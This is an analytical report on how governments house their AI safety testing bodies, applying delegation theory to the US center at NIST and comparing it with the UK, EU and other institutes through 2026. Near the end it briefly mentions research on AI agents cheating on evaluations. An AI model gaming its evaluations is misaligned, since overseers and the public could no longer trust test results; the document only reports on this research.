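# Where governments place their AI safety bodies, and how placement affects scientific and political priorities

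## Government AI safety bodies and what their placement means

An AI safety body is a government unit that tests advanced AI systems or researches their risks. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body, or something close to one, by autumn 2024.

Governments have put their AI safety bodies in different kinds of institutions. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, and the British one is part of a science ministry. The EU's sits in a directorate of the European Commission and also enforces AI law, while France split the job between a computer science institute and a metrology laboratory. Placement here includes the department or agency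 that contains the body (its host), the chain of command above it, its legal basis, and who controls its head, budget and publications. The question is whether placement changes what these bodies study, what they publish and whose wishes they follow.

The American body began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Here, "the US center" refers to this body under any of its three names. The British body, UK AISI, was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now the AI Security Institute.

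### What the bodies do

Government AI safety bodies mostly test frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. In a pre-deployment evaluation, they test a model's capabilities and risks before its public release. The company gives the testers access, and they set the model tasks that would show whether it could, for example, help an attacker break into a network or help someone make a biological weapon. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said that developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. By then CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The results inform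 the government and the company, which can then choose to fix its product.

Besides testing, AI safety bodies do other work that Araujo and colleagues group under research, standards and cooperation. Much of the research is about testing itself, because the science of measuring what a model can do is young. Their standards range from voluntary guidelines, as in Japan and the US, to codes that feed into regulation, as in the EU. They cooperate with other governments through joint tests and summits.

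Araujo and colleagues treat the lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the British, American and Japanese institutes. This was still true in the US in November 2026. President Trump's executive order of June 2 told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The exception is the EU AI Office, which was the only body in the international network with regulatory powers in the Centre for Future Generations' autumn 2024 survey (*The global AI safety institute network, explained*).

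A testing body that cannot demand access must give AI companies a reason to cooperate. Companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with UK AISI because it did the best work, although this evidence is anecdotal. A unit inside government can also offer classified rooms and staff with security clearances. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory reviews, argued in November 2026 that outside testing organizations lack the clearances and capacity to replace the government. Testers also gain some credibility from a host agency known for neutral measurement.

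Companies and the public judge a safety body's reputation by different standards, so a placement that reassures one can easily worry the other. Companies want discretion, and the Centre for Future Generations suspected that the EU AI Office would find it harder to win their trust while also enforcing rules against them. The public wants to know that the testers aren't lenient with companies, and Araujo and colleagues report critics who thought the institutes' closeness to industry might already affect their impartiality.

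### The parts of placement

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) divides the design of AI institutions into purpose, geography (membership and jurisdiction) and capacity (people and infrastructure), and warns that early choices are hard to undo. This scheme suits designing a new institution, but more detailed checks are more useful for judging an existing one. An outsider can make most of these checks using public documents and press reports.

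The first things to examine are a safety body's host and the host's purpose. NIST's page for its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include serving as industry's primary point of contact in government, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) These are competing mandates, meaning duties within one organization that conflict with each other. An office might honestly both speak for an industry and examine its products, but the combination shows where problems could arise.

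AI safety bodies also differ in how many layers separate them from an elected leader. The head of the US center answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president. UK AISI has a shorter chain because it is part of a ministry whose secretary of state normally sits in Parliament. A body with a shorter chain gets attention from political leaders faster but has less protection from their pressure.

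The legal basis of an AI safety body determines how easily a government can change it. A minister or a successor can revise a ministerial decision, but changing a statute requires the legislature. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and the department gave it its new name and tasks. The Centre for Future Generations expected the EU AI Office to have steadier funding because it is established in legislation.

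The head of a safety body may be a political appointee, who is chosen by elected leaders and usually leaves when they do, or a career official, who is a permanent civil servant hired under merit rules. The power to remove the head probably matters more than the power to appoint one, because a director who can be dismissed overnight has reason to guess at wishes that nobody has voiced. In April 2026 Collin Burns, formerly of the AI company Anthropic, was reportedly out as director of the US center after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary published that July, attributed the removal to the White House and partly to its dislike of Anthropic.

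Funding and hiring are linked, because whoever approves a safety body's posts and pay decides whether it can employ people AI companies also want to hire. Congress sets the US center's funding each year, through NIST. UK AISI began with about £100 million and a promise that its 2024/25 level of funding would continue until 2030. A body with several years of funding secured can start a long study that ministers might find dull or politically awkward.

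Finally, a government scientist needs publication clearance before releasing findings. This approval may come from the body's own head, the host, the ministry above or the leader's office. Outsiders often learn who holds this power only when clearance is refused. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump administration officials had told the US center to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out the June executive order.

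### Formal and actual independence

Nearly all of these checks have two answers, one for a body's independence in law (formal independence) and one for its independence in practice (actual independence).

Officially, the US center is still part of NIST. The Department of Commerce said in June 2025 that the center would continue to operate there, and NIST's website still listed it there in November 2026. But in October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story, cited a report by The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to co-manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The White House now planned to take in three of the center's senior staff, who would report to the same two men. On November 8, in AP's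 *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former officials described an informal reporting line to a White House office.

All of that rests on unnamed sources, but one public document is consistent with it. In a letter released on June 30, Senator Ted Budd wrote about the publication halt to Cairncross and Kratsios but not to the Commerce Secretary (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He may have chosen them because of their part in the June order. In November, Cairncross lost his post, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. An informal chain of command depends on the people in it, because no statute determines who takes over when one of them leaves.

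Being close to political leaders can also help a safety body. AP also reported the argument that a place nearer the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use both, since AP put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British body's. UK AISI has little formal distance from its ministry and no regulatory powers, yet Transformer described it as its government's primary office for overseeing frontier AI. Making a tester an arm's-length body, which is a public body outside a ministry's direct line of command, would protect it from instructions but would not make anyone in government listen to it.

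The US center has published some research since the June halt, so AP's statement that it had stopped publishing its research is too strong. NIST's list of publications in late November 2026 included an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, and a set of practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. Either the halt never covered everything or someone has since relaxed it.

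### The main bodies and their hosts

The US row below describes the situation in November 2026. The other rows describe autumn 2024, except that the UK row uses AISI's newer name. They draw on surveys by Araujo and colleagues and the Centre for Future Generations. Canada, South Korea and India were still planning or debating their bodies then, so their rows are the most likely to be out of date.

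| Body | Host | Origin and legal basis | Powers over companies | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Announced November 2023; re-established by the Commerce Secretary in June 2025 | None; voluntary agreements | November 2026 |
| UK: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government announcement of November 2023; grew out of a taskforce | None; voluntary cooperation | Autumn 2024 |
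| EU: AI Office | DG Connect, a directorate-general of the European Commission | Launched in 2024, with the AI Act behind it | Enforces the AI Act | Autumn 2024 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, or the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (the surveys differ) | Set up by the government in February 2024 | None | Autumn 2024 |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Existing center from 2022, given the safety role in 2024 | None | Autumn 2024 |
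| France: AI Evaluation Center | Inria (computer science) and LNE (metrology) | Joint project of two existing institutes, 2024 | None | Autumn 2024 |
| Canada: planned institute | Not yet public | C$50 million in the 2024 federal budget | Not yet public | Autumn 2024 |
| South Korea | Not yet public | Had joined the network agreement; few details announced | Not yet public | Autumn 2024 |
| India | No body yet | Under discussion | None | Autumn 2024 |

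Even identifying an institute's parent body can be difficult. Araujo and colleagues placed Japan's institute under a national science council, while the Centre for Future Generations named an IT promotion agency as its parent. Both may be right if one body sets the institute's direction and the other provides its offices and salaries, in which case an observer would need to know which one the director answers to. China is not included because its AI Safety Network appeared to Araujo and colleagues to have little government involvement.

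### Scientific and political priorities

Scientific priorities are choices about what to study, which methods to use, and what to publish, made to learn more about the risks of AI. Political priorities are whatever serves the government's current program. Political priorities often do not compromise scientific ones.

Scientific and political priorities can coincide. A model that can break into computer networks is a serious research subject and also worries ministers. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes the laboratory's AI work as driven by congressional mandates, presidential orders, federal policies and the needs of industry and researchers, as well as by NIST's own expertise. Taxpayers fund the laboratory, and elected governments are entitled to direct its work. But when a safety body works on something the government cares about, that proves very little about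 whether politics or science set its priorities.

The informative cases are those where scientific and political priorities differ. The US center's duty to oppose burdensome regulation abroad can only be a political priority, since no measurement problem calls for it. The center's choice of risks is harder to classify, because it could have a scientific or a political motive. NIST tells the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations, the British, American and Japanese institutes and the EU AI Office had also voiced concern about humanity losing control of smarter-than-human systems. A scientist could defend the narrower list on the ground that testers should start with what they can measure, but a politician could also like it because it leaves out the risks that feed demands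 for regulation. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does open by saying that the country refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

It is also hard to tell whether science or politics determines which assessments are published. An assessment of a Chinese model can be both scientifically sound and politically useful. Knowing whether politics determined the choice would require seeing any completed assessments of American models that were not published. The testing agreements also carry some political direction. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not list the terms that changed.

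### Why the effect of placement is hard to isolate

Fewer than ten of these bodies exist, and by late 2026 none had been a safety institute for much more than three years. With so few cases, almost any pattern can be an accident. The Centre for Future Generations thought that converting an existing office tends to be more bureaucratic than building a new one. The EU AI Office seemed to fit this pattern, since more than 100 days after its launch it had neither a chief scientist nor a head for its AI safety unit. But Singapore had also converted an existing body, and that body had already red-teamed a frontier model (deliberately attacked it to find its weaknesses).

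Budget differences make it hard to isolate the effect of placement in the most popular comparison, between UK AISI, which is in a ministry, and its American counterpart, which is in a standards laboratory. UK AISI's budget is about eight times as large, so if it does more, the reason could be either its placement or its funding.

A government's policy aims also influence where it places its AI safety body. A government that plans to regulate will tend to choose a regulator as host, while one that prefers voluntary standards can use a standards laboratory. Those aims may then explain both the choice of host and the body's later priorities, in which case attributing the priorities to the host would be a mistake.

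The American case helps a little because the center's host stayed the same. NIST housed it under Joe Biden and Donald Trump, through all three of its names, while its mission moved toward national security and competition with China. A change of host therefore cannot explain the shift, and new instructions from above are the obvious candidate. This case alone cannot establish whether a different host would have resisted those instructions. That would require a comparison with bodies elsewhere, which is difficult because their governments were changing too. British voters removed the party that founded UK AISI eight months after it was founded, and EU voters chose a new Parliament within weeks of the AI Office's launch.

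*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January, they will control the center's budget while a president from another party directs its work. If the center starts publishing more in 2027, there will be at least two possible explanations unrelated to its placement.

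## Theory: how a host department can shape a technical unit

Economists and political scientists treat the relationship between a technical unit and its host as a delegation problem. A principal (the host, or the politicians above it) gives work to an agent (the unit) that knows more about the work but may have different aims. Most of this theory is about legislatures and agencies, or employers and employees, so applying it to AI safety bodies takes some judgment.

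### When a host leaves its experts alone

Suppose a host must decide how readily to warn the public about AI models. The best policy depends on how dangerous the models are, which the host doesn't know. Call the policy x and the danger ω, and let the outcome be x + ω. The host wants an outcome of 0, and its loss is the square of the distance from 0, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

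If ω averages zero and has variance σ² (a measure of the host's uncertainty), an uninformed host does best by choosing x = 0, and its average loss is σ². An expert who knows ω can produce any outcome exactly, so an expert who prefers an outcome of b will choose x = b − ω, and the host will lose b² every time. The host therefore does better by delegating to the expert whenever b² is less than σ².

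Suppose σ is 3, so the host's loss from deciding without the expert is 9. If the expert's aims differ from the host's by b = 2, the loss from delegating is only 4, so the host lets the expert decide. Then an election brings in ministers whose aims are further from the expert's, and b rises to 4. The loss from delegating is now 16, so the ministers take back control, even though neither the organization chart nor the expert's knowledge has changed.

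The result doesn't depend on squaring the losses. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) measures loss by plain distance. Under this measure, if ω follows a normal distribution with σ = 3, an uninformed host loses about 2.4 on average, which is still between 2 and 4. The paper's model also allows partial delegation, because the legislature sets a range of policies from which the bureaucrat may choose. An AI safety body usually reports rather than decides, so its host delegates the choice of which risks to test, how to test them and what to publish. A host could easily leave the methods to the scientists and keep the other two choices for itself.

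Uncertainty can change as well. *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* (Gailmard) models a legislature that can spend resources on its own investigation before it delegates. If an investigation cut σ from 3 to 1.5, the loss from deciding alone would be 2.25, and the legislature would no longer let the expert with b = 2 decide, even though nobody's aims had changed. A ministry that hires its own AI advisers should therefore be more willing to overrule its testers.

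All these losses are losses to the host department, so the model shows when control is worthwhile for the people in charge there, whose goals may differ from the public's.

### Appointment and removal

A host that chooses a unit's head can reduce b directly. If the ministers in the example appoint someone whose aims differ from theirs by only 1, their loss from delegating is 1 instead of 16. A political appointee may therefore have more day-to-day freedom than a career official in the same post. But the disagreement remains, now between the head and the scientists.

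The power to remove people also affects whether they become experts. Gailmard and Patty start from the fact that much of what makes a bureaucrat useful, such as knowing how policy gets made and how an agency keeps its records, is worth little in another job. An AI tester has little reason to spend months learning what intelligence agencies know about attackers if the tester expects to lose the job or to have no say in how the government uses that knowledge.

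Their model has two periods and two kinds of bureaucrat: "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who care only about pay. The bureaucrat decides whether to do the work of becoming an expert, makes policy within the limits the legislature has set, and then chooses whether to stay or take a better-paid job outside. Those who want to stay keep their jobs with a probability that represents security of tenure. The legislature then sets new limits, knowing who has become an expert.

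Slackers never learn, because learning costs them effort and doesn't raise their pay. Zealots learn if they expect enough freedom to use what they know. A simplified example shows how the conditions interact:

- Learning costs an expert 5, and using the knowledge with a free hand is worth 4 in each period. Staying for the second period means giving up 1 in outside pay. If p is the chance of keeping the job, the expected gain is 4 + 3p, which exceeds 5 only when p is above one-third.
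- If the host restricts the expert so that the knowledge is worth 2 per period, the gain is at most 3. Even a permanent job is no longer enough.
- If the expert has a free hand but outside employers raise the forgone pay to 3.5, the gain is at most 4.5, which is also too little.

(The example leaves out one part of the original model, the policy benefits that an expert who quits still gets from a successor's work.)

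Gailmard and Patty find only two possible results. In one, nobody becomes an expert, the legislature grants no discretion and everyone soon leaves. In the other, the zealots become experts and stay, and the legislature tolerates their opinions because it needs their knowledge. Neither result produces the old civil service ideal of "neutral competence", in which experts without policy views carry out whatever the legislature wants. If this is right, a government that staffs an AI safety body with people who have made a career of AI risk should expect them to have opinions about it.

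### Money and hiring

Besides posts and pay, the host usually controls how much computing power a unit can buy, which limits the experiments it can run. In Gailmard and Patty's model, discretion can substitute for salary only for "zealots", the officials who care about policy, so a host that offers low pay needs to give them discretion to keep them. Matching outside salaries would keep more experts, including "slackers", who don't care about policy.

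This model only partly fits AI testing, because many of the skills are useful outside government. Someone who learns to measure a model's hacking ability in government can sell that skill to an AI company. Gailmard and Patty say that the labor market rewards general skills on its own, and they assume that expertise doesn't raise outside pay enough to tempt slackers to acquire it. In AI, expertise may well raise pay that much. A government unit could then easily attract people who want two years of training but struggle to keep anyone who knows how to use the results in government. The model's results still hold if at least some of the expertise is specific to government work, which is probably true of anything involving classified threats.

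### The host's mission and clients

A host department also decides whom the unit serves and what counts as success. Staff in a standards laboratory mostly hear from companies that want usable measurements, while staff in a security agency mostly hear from officials who worry about attackers. Over time, this contact can affect which problems the staff consider important, even if nobody gives an order.

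*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) makes the effect more precise by modelling an agent who divides effort between several tasks. If an hour of work is equally burdensome on every task, the agent gains by moving time from a badly rewarded task to a well rewarded one. The employer could raise the reward for the neglected task, but when performance is hard to measure, this makes the agent's income depend heavily on luck. In the paper's example, paying teachers for their students' test scores may lead them to work more on the basic skills the tests cover and less on curiosity or creative thinking. It can be better to pay them a fixed wage that depends on neither.

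Government scientists rarely earn large bonuses, but money isn't the only kind of reward. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his work moved from pay alone to incentive systems that make extensive use of nonfinancial instruments. According to Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, Congress can hold unpleasant hearings and change an American agency's budget or jurisdiction, and the president can block its initiatives, remove its political appointees and change its budget requests.

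Biber concludes that agencies will neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals that are easier to measure. This happens even if the agency sincerely shares the politicians' goals and no industry has captured it. For an AI safety body, serving industry and testing its products can support each other, because good relations with companies may bring earlier access to their models. The two tasks conflict once the safety body finds something that a company wants to keep quiet. A host department can also count signed agreements and finished evaluations much more easily than it can judge a slow study of whether the tests measure the right thing.

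Separating the tasks is one possible remedy. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with stronger incentives for the first. An AI safety body could give urgent requests from ministers to one team and research on methods to another. Biber warns, however, that an agency's goals are often too entangled to split in practice. In an AI safety body, for example, a team that never tests a real model would probably do worse research on testing. Biber also warns that agencies resist attempts to change their culture from outside.

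A unit is in a harder position when its whole purpose is secondary for its host. In *Offices of Goodness*, Schlanger (2014) studies offices that a government creates inside an agency to protect a value that constrains the agency's main mission. Her standard example is civil rights in a police force. An AI safety body resembles one of these offices if its host mainly promotes the industry, but much less so if the host exists to reduce risk.

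Such an office has influence but no authority over the rest of the agency. In an earlier draft, Schlanger warned against taking its effectiveness for granted, and argued that its influence and its commitment both take deliberate work to produce and maintain. The two can conflict, because colleagues may stop inviting staff to meetings if they always object, and staff may stop objecting so that they are still invited.

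The Department of Homeland Security had an office of this kind for civil rights and civil liberties. According to ProPublica, an investigation by the office led the immigration enforcement agency to accept new oversight, after reports that the agency had run facial recognition searches on millions of Maryland drivers. Although Congress had created the office by statute, the Trump administration told its employees and those of two other offices on March 21, 2025, that it was firing them (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026). A spokesperson said that the offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement" (FEDagent, *DHS Cuts Three Civil Rights Offices for “Obstructing” Immigration Enforcement*). Schlanger wrote in Democracy Journal that the department seemed to be following a conservative plan to shrink the civil rights office's role and move it under the general counsel.

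### Publication clearance

A host that controls publication can change what outsiders believe without altering any findings. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI models, 40 are unsafe. A government unit tests 80 of them, chosen without regard to safety, so it tests 32 unsafe models and 48 safe ones. The tests are accurate, and the host can withhold results but can't change them. Readers know all these numbers and which results the host releases.

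If the host releases only good results, the public sees 48 reports and hears nothing about the other 52 models. All 40 unsafe models are among those 52, so a model without a report has a 77% chance of being unsafe (0.40/0.52). The same arithmetic gives different answers under other rules:

| What the host releases | Models with no report | Unsafe models among them | Chance that a model with no report is unsafe |
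|---|---|---|---|
| Every result | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Only good results | 52 | 40 | 77% |
| Only bad results | 68 | 8 | 12% |
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 40% |

If a host releases no reviews, silence about one model gives no reason to suspect it more than any other. American officials reportedly told the US center to withhold all its model reviews in June 2026. Withholding everything could appeal to a host that wants to avoid embarrassing particular companies, but the public also loses the 48 reassuring reports and can't tell any of the models apart.

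These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Readers who don't know that the host withholds bad results will still think an unreported model has a 40% chance of being unsafe, when the true figure is 77%. The figures also change if the unit tests more of the risky models. If the host can rewrite findings, the published reports become less reliable too. For example, if it turns a quarter of the 32 bad results into good ones, the public sees 56 good reports, of which 8 are false, so a model with a good report has a 14% chance of being unsafe instead of none.

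When research needs clearance before publication, scientists who expect a long fight over one topic may choose another, and those who need publications for an academic career may not join. Some restrictions have an innocent explanation, however. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should limit outside activities most strictly when the main work is hard to measure, as it is in much of government science. Host departments also have to keep companies' trade secrets and instructions for making weapons out of publications.

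### Access to secrets and companies

A host department can influence which risks a technical unit studies through the access it provides. If the host has secure rooms and can sponsor security clearances, the unit can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. A unit without these will tend to work on risks it can examine with public information. Its priorities may then appear to be based on scientific judgment when they mostly reflect who had clearance.

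Access to classified information also limits what a unit can publish. A scientist who uses it to evaluate a model may be unable to publish the result or explain the method, so other researchers can't check the work. Moving a unit closer to the intelligence agencies could therefore improve its tests for some dangers but weaken outside scrutiny of all its testing.

The host department also affects a unit's access to companies. Where cooperation is voluntary, the host's reputation and the terms of its agreements determine which models the unit sees and how early. A company that can withdraw has some power over the testers, who may hesitate to publish a harsh result if they could lose access to the next model. Legal powers reduce this dependence, but they also give companies a reason to hand over only what the law requires.

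### A seat in policy decisions

The host department decides whether the unit's head attends the meetings where officials make decisions or learns of the decisions afterwards. If the head attends, the unit writes more short assessments and fewer long studies, because officials want answers within days. Its findings are more likely to affect decisions, but a head who helped to make a policy also has a reason to defend it when later tests go badly.

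Biber describes two ways for one agency to influence another. It can act as a "lobbyist", commenting on the other's decisions with little or no legal effect, or as a "regulator", which can block those decisions. His examples of regulators are the White House budget office, which reviews other agencies' rules for economic efficiency, and the Fish and Wildlife Service, which other agencies must consult about endangered species. The president enforces the budget office's decisions, and citizens can sue to enforce the endangered species rules.

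Most AI safety bodies would be lobbyists in this scheme. If the law required a defense ministry to get a safety body's approval before using a new model, the body would become a regulator of that ministry. The power to block a decision makes a neglected goal much harder to ignore, but Biber points out that it requires either political leaders' time or a lot of litigation.

### Insulation or closeness

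Insulation means fixed terms, secure budgets, control over publication and other protections against political instructions. Its main benefit is that people can believe the findings. Readers have little reason to trust a reassuring report from a government tester if they think the government would have buried or rewritten an alarming one. Secure jobs also encourage experts to acquire knowledge that takes years to become useful. A host department can provide some of this protection itself if its leaders have enough standing to withstand pressure from above.

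Politicians may also have other reasons to insulate an agency. Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that groups in power fear losing it, so they protect their favored agencies with rules that their successors will find hard to undo. Their opponents bargain for rules that weaken the agency, and the two sides reach a compromise that nobody would choose if they simply wanted the agency to work well. David Lewis argued in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) that Congress is more inclined to insulate an agency when Congress and the president are in conflict, while presidents generally try to keep control. An AI safety body may therefore be insulated more because parties disagreed than because they respected science.

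The case for placing a unit close to political leaders rests on accountability as well as attention and money. Unlike scientists, ministers answer to voters. Gailmard and Patty's result strengthens this argument, because the experts most likely to stay in government have unusually strong policy views, and insulating them protects those views along with their findings. If an insulated unit spends ten years on a danger that voters and their representatives consider minor, it is hard to say who should correct it.

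The case for insulating a technical unit from politics is strongest for its findings. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon doesn't depend on who won an election, but how much risk to accept in return for economic growth is properly a political question. Choosing what to test requires both scientific knowledge, to see which dangers are plausible, and political judgment, to decide which ones matter most. A government could give its testers control over methods and publication, set their broad priorities openly and leave them some money for problems that ministers haven't thought of. It could still put pressure on them through appointments and budgets.

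### Predictions to test

These arguments lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- A unit's priorities should shift after a change of government even if its host stays the same, and most of all where the new leaders disagree strongly with the staff. If the host matters more than the leaders, priorities should stay steady through elections and shift when the unit moves.
- When a unit loses discretion or job security, the staff who care most about policy should become more likely to leave, and their replacements should learn less of what is useful only in government.
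- A unit whose host promotes industry should do less work that is slow, hard to measure and unwelcome to companies, even when nobody has told it to. Written orders to drop such work would be evidence of direct control instead.
- If clearance is selective, unwelcome findings should take longer to appear than welcome ones of similar quality. Equal delays would suggest caution or a shortage of reviewers.
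- Insulated bodies should have steadier research programs, while bodies close to political leaders should have more effect on policy and larger swings in their budgets.
- Congress should try harder to write protections for the US center into law whenever the president's opponents control it, and the president should resist.

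## The US center in the Commerce Department, 2023 to 2026

The American center has stayed in the Commerce Department under two very different administrations, so its history is a partial test of whether the host department or the leaders above it matter more. The result is mixed. The new leaders changed the center's mission, directors and freedom to publish, but its scientists kept working on many of the same measurement problems.

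### Why the Biden administration chose NIST

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in the UK. Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser in Biden's White House, became director in February 2024. The initial budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary source.

NIST was a natural choice. Its staff had tested companies' face recognition software for about two decades and published the results under the companies' names. In January 2023, they had also released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST isn't a regulator, so companies could let it examine unreleased models without worrying that it would fine them. This mattered a lot because no law required companies to show their models to anyone.

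One argument against housing the center at NIST is that companies trust NIST because it can't punish them, which also means it can't make them cooperate. NIST usually writes standards by building agreement among many parties, a process poorly suited to a model that a company wants to release in three weeks. The Commerce Department also exists largely to help American business, which makes it an awkward place for an office that may have to report that an American product is dangerous.

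The center's small budget was another weakness. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still gave it as $10 million in November 2026. By then the center had testing agreements with five large AI developers, up from two in 2024. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI, one of the five, called in early June 2026 for the government to strengthen the center. Companies don't often ask for their inspectors to be better funded, but the center's testing was voluntary, and a strong federal tester might have helped companies argue against stricter rules.

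The institute's first job was to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). This included national security from early on. In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from the defense, energy, homeland security and health departments. They included the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. A small office in a standards laboratory was therefore coordinating some of the most powerful agencies in the government, with no authority over them. Within two years, the White House gave two of these agencies the lead on part of the same work.

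### Lutnick's new instructions

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the center's first name change on June 3, 2025. The headline of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

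The institute had only voluntary agreements and draft guidance, so it had never been able to limit anyone. Lutnick's promise makes more sense as a message to industry about the new administration's attitude. He also said the center would make sure AI systems remained secure "to our national security standards". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" because it committed the center to upholding standards while promising that standards wouldn't hold companies back.

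Nextgov expected the center to pay more attention to commercial AI's potential while continuing to test systems for safety problems and vulnerabilities. A week after the announcement, NIST (2025) confirmed in slides for its outside advisory committee that the center would stay within the laboratory and work with its existing AI programs.

NIST's own leaders could have offered little protection. The same slides show that an acting director was running the laboratory and that six of the seven leadership changes listed were acting appointments, including those of the chief counsel and the chief financial officer. Acting officials are in a poor position to argue with a cabinet secretary, and there is no public sign that anyone at NIST tried.

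NIST still opens the center's mission with a sentence from those slides, with "SI" in place of "AI". The main additions to the founding job that Nextgov described concern other countries. Besides opposing foreign regulation, the center now evaluates adversaries' AI systems, looks for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in them, and assesses the state of international competition. The voluntary agreements, the guidelines and the work with other agencies predate Lutnick.

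### What the center published

NIST lists 21 releases from the center between 2024 and May 2026, ten from when it was the AI Safety Institute and eleven from when it was CAISI. The table sorts them by subject, using NIST's one-line descriptions. The counts are rough because some entries could fit in two rows, the list may omit some publications, and a meeting announcement counts as much as a long technical report.

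| Subject of the release | As the AI Safety Institute | As CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pre-deployment tests with UK AISI | 2 | 0 |
| Evaluations of Chinese models | 0 | 2 |
| Draft safety guidance for developers | 2 | 0 |
| Measurement methods; security and standards for AI agents | 1 | 5 |
| Agreements and joint work with companies, nonprofits and US agencies | 2 | 3 |
| International network of AI safety bodies | 2 | 1 |
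| Unclear from the description | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 11 |

The clearest change is that the center's published evaluations shifted from American models to Chinese ones. Under its first name, it published two pre-deployment tests of American models. As CAISI, it published two evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and its releases up to May 2026 include no test of a named American model. This is a very small sample, but the shift is consistent with Lutnick's instructions.

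The center had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the list of published evaluations includes only two from its CAISI period. The published evaluations therefore don't show that it had stopped testing American models. Most of its results were already going to companies and officials without reaching the public, months before anyone reported a halt to publication.

NIST's broader list of AI news includes one possible exception, a joint exercise by UK AISI and CAISI, which NIST listed between the DeepSeek evaluation of May 2026 and a program NIST launched in July. If the exercise was another test of an American model, the kind of cooperation seen in 2024 had resumed, and some of it became public at about the time of the halt.

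The center's agreements with companies also continued after the change of government. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed in 2024, stayed when the center renegotiated the terms. Axios had earlier expected the center to pivot from safety to acceleration, but in May 2026 it reported that the testing had continued. It described the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as part of a sharp change in a White House that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails. The same president's administration had thus moved away from safety testing and then partly back towards it.

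The center's research on measurement changed least. AI 800-3, a NIST publication from the CAISI period, argues that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model before they interpret a test. This choice can change the conclusion they draw from the same scores. Suppose one AI model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 74. If the questions are a random sample of a much larger set, each score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the evaluator cares only about those 100 questions, there is no sampling error, and the only uncertainty comes from how much each AI model's score varies when it retakes the test.

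Work on this problem is useful whichever party is in power. So are a companion report on monitoring AI systems after their release and the center's research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations. Agents are hard to test partly because, as computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told AP, an evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. NIST is a good place to do this work.

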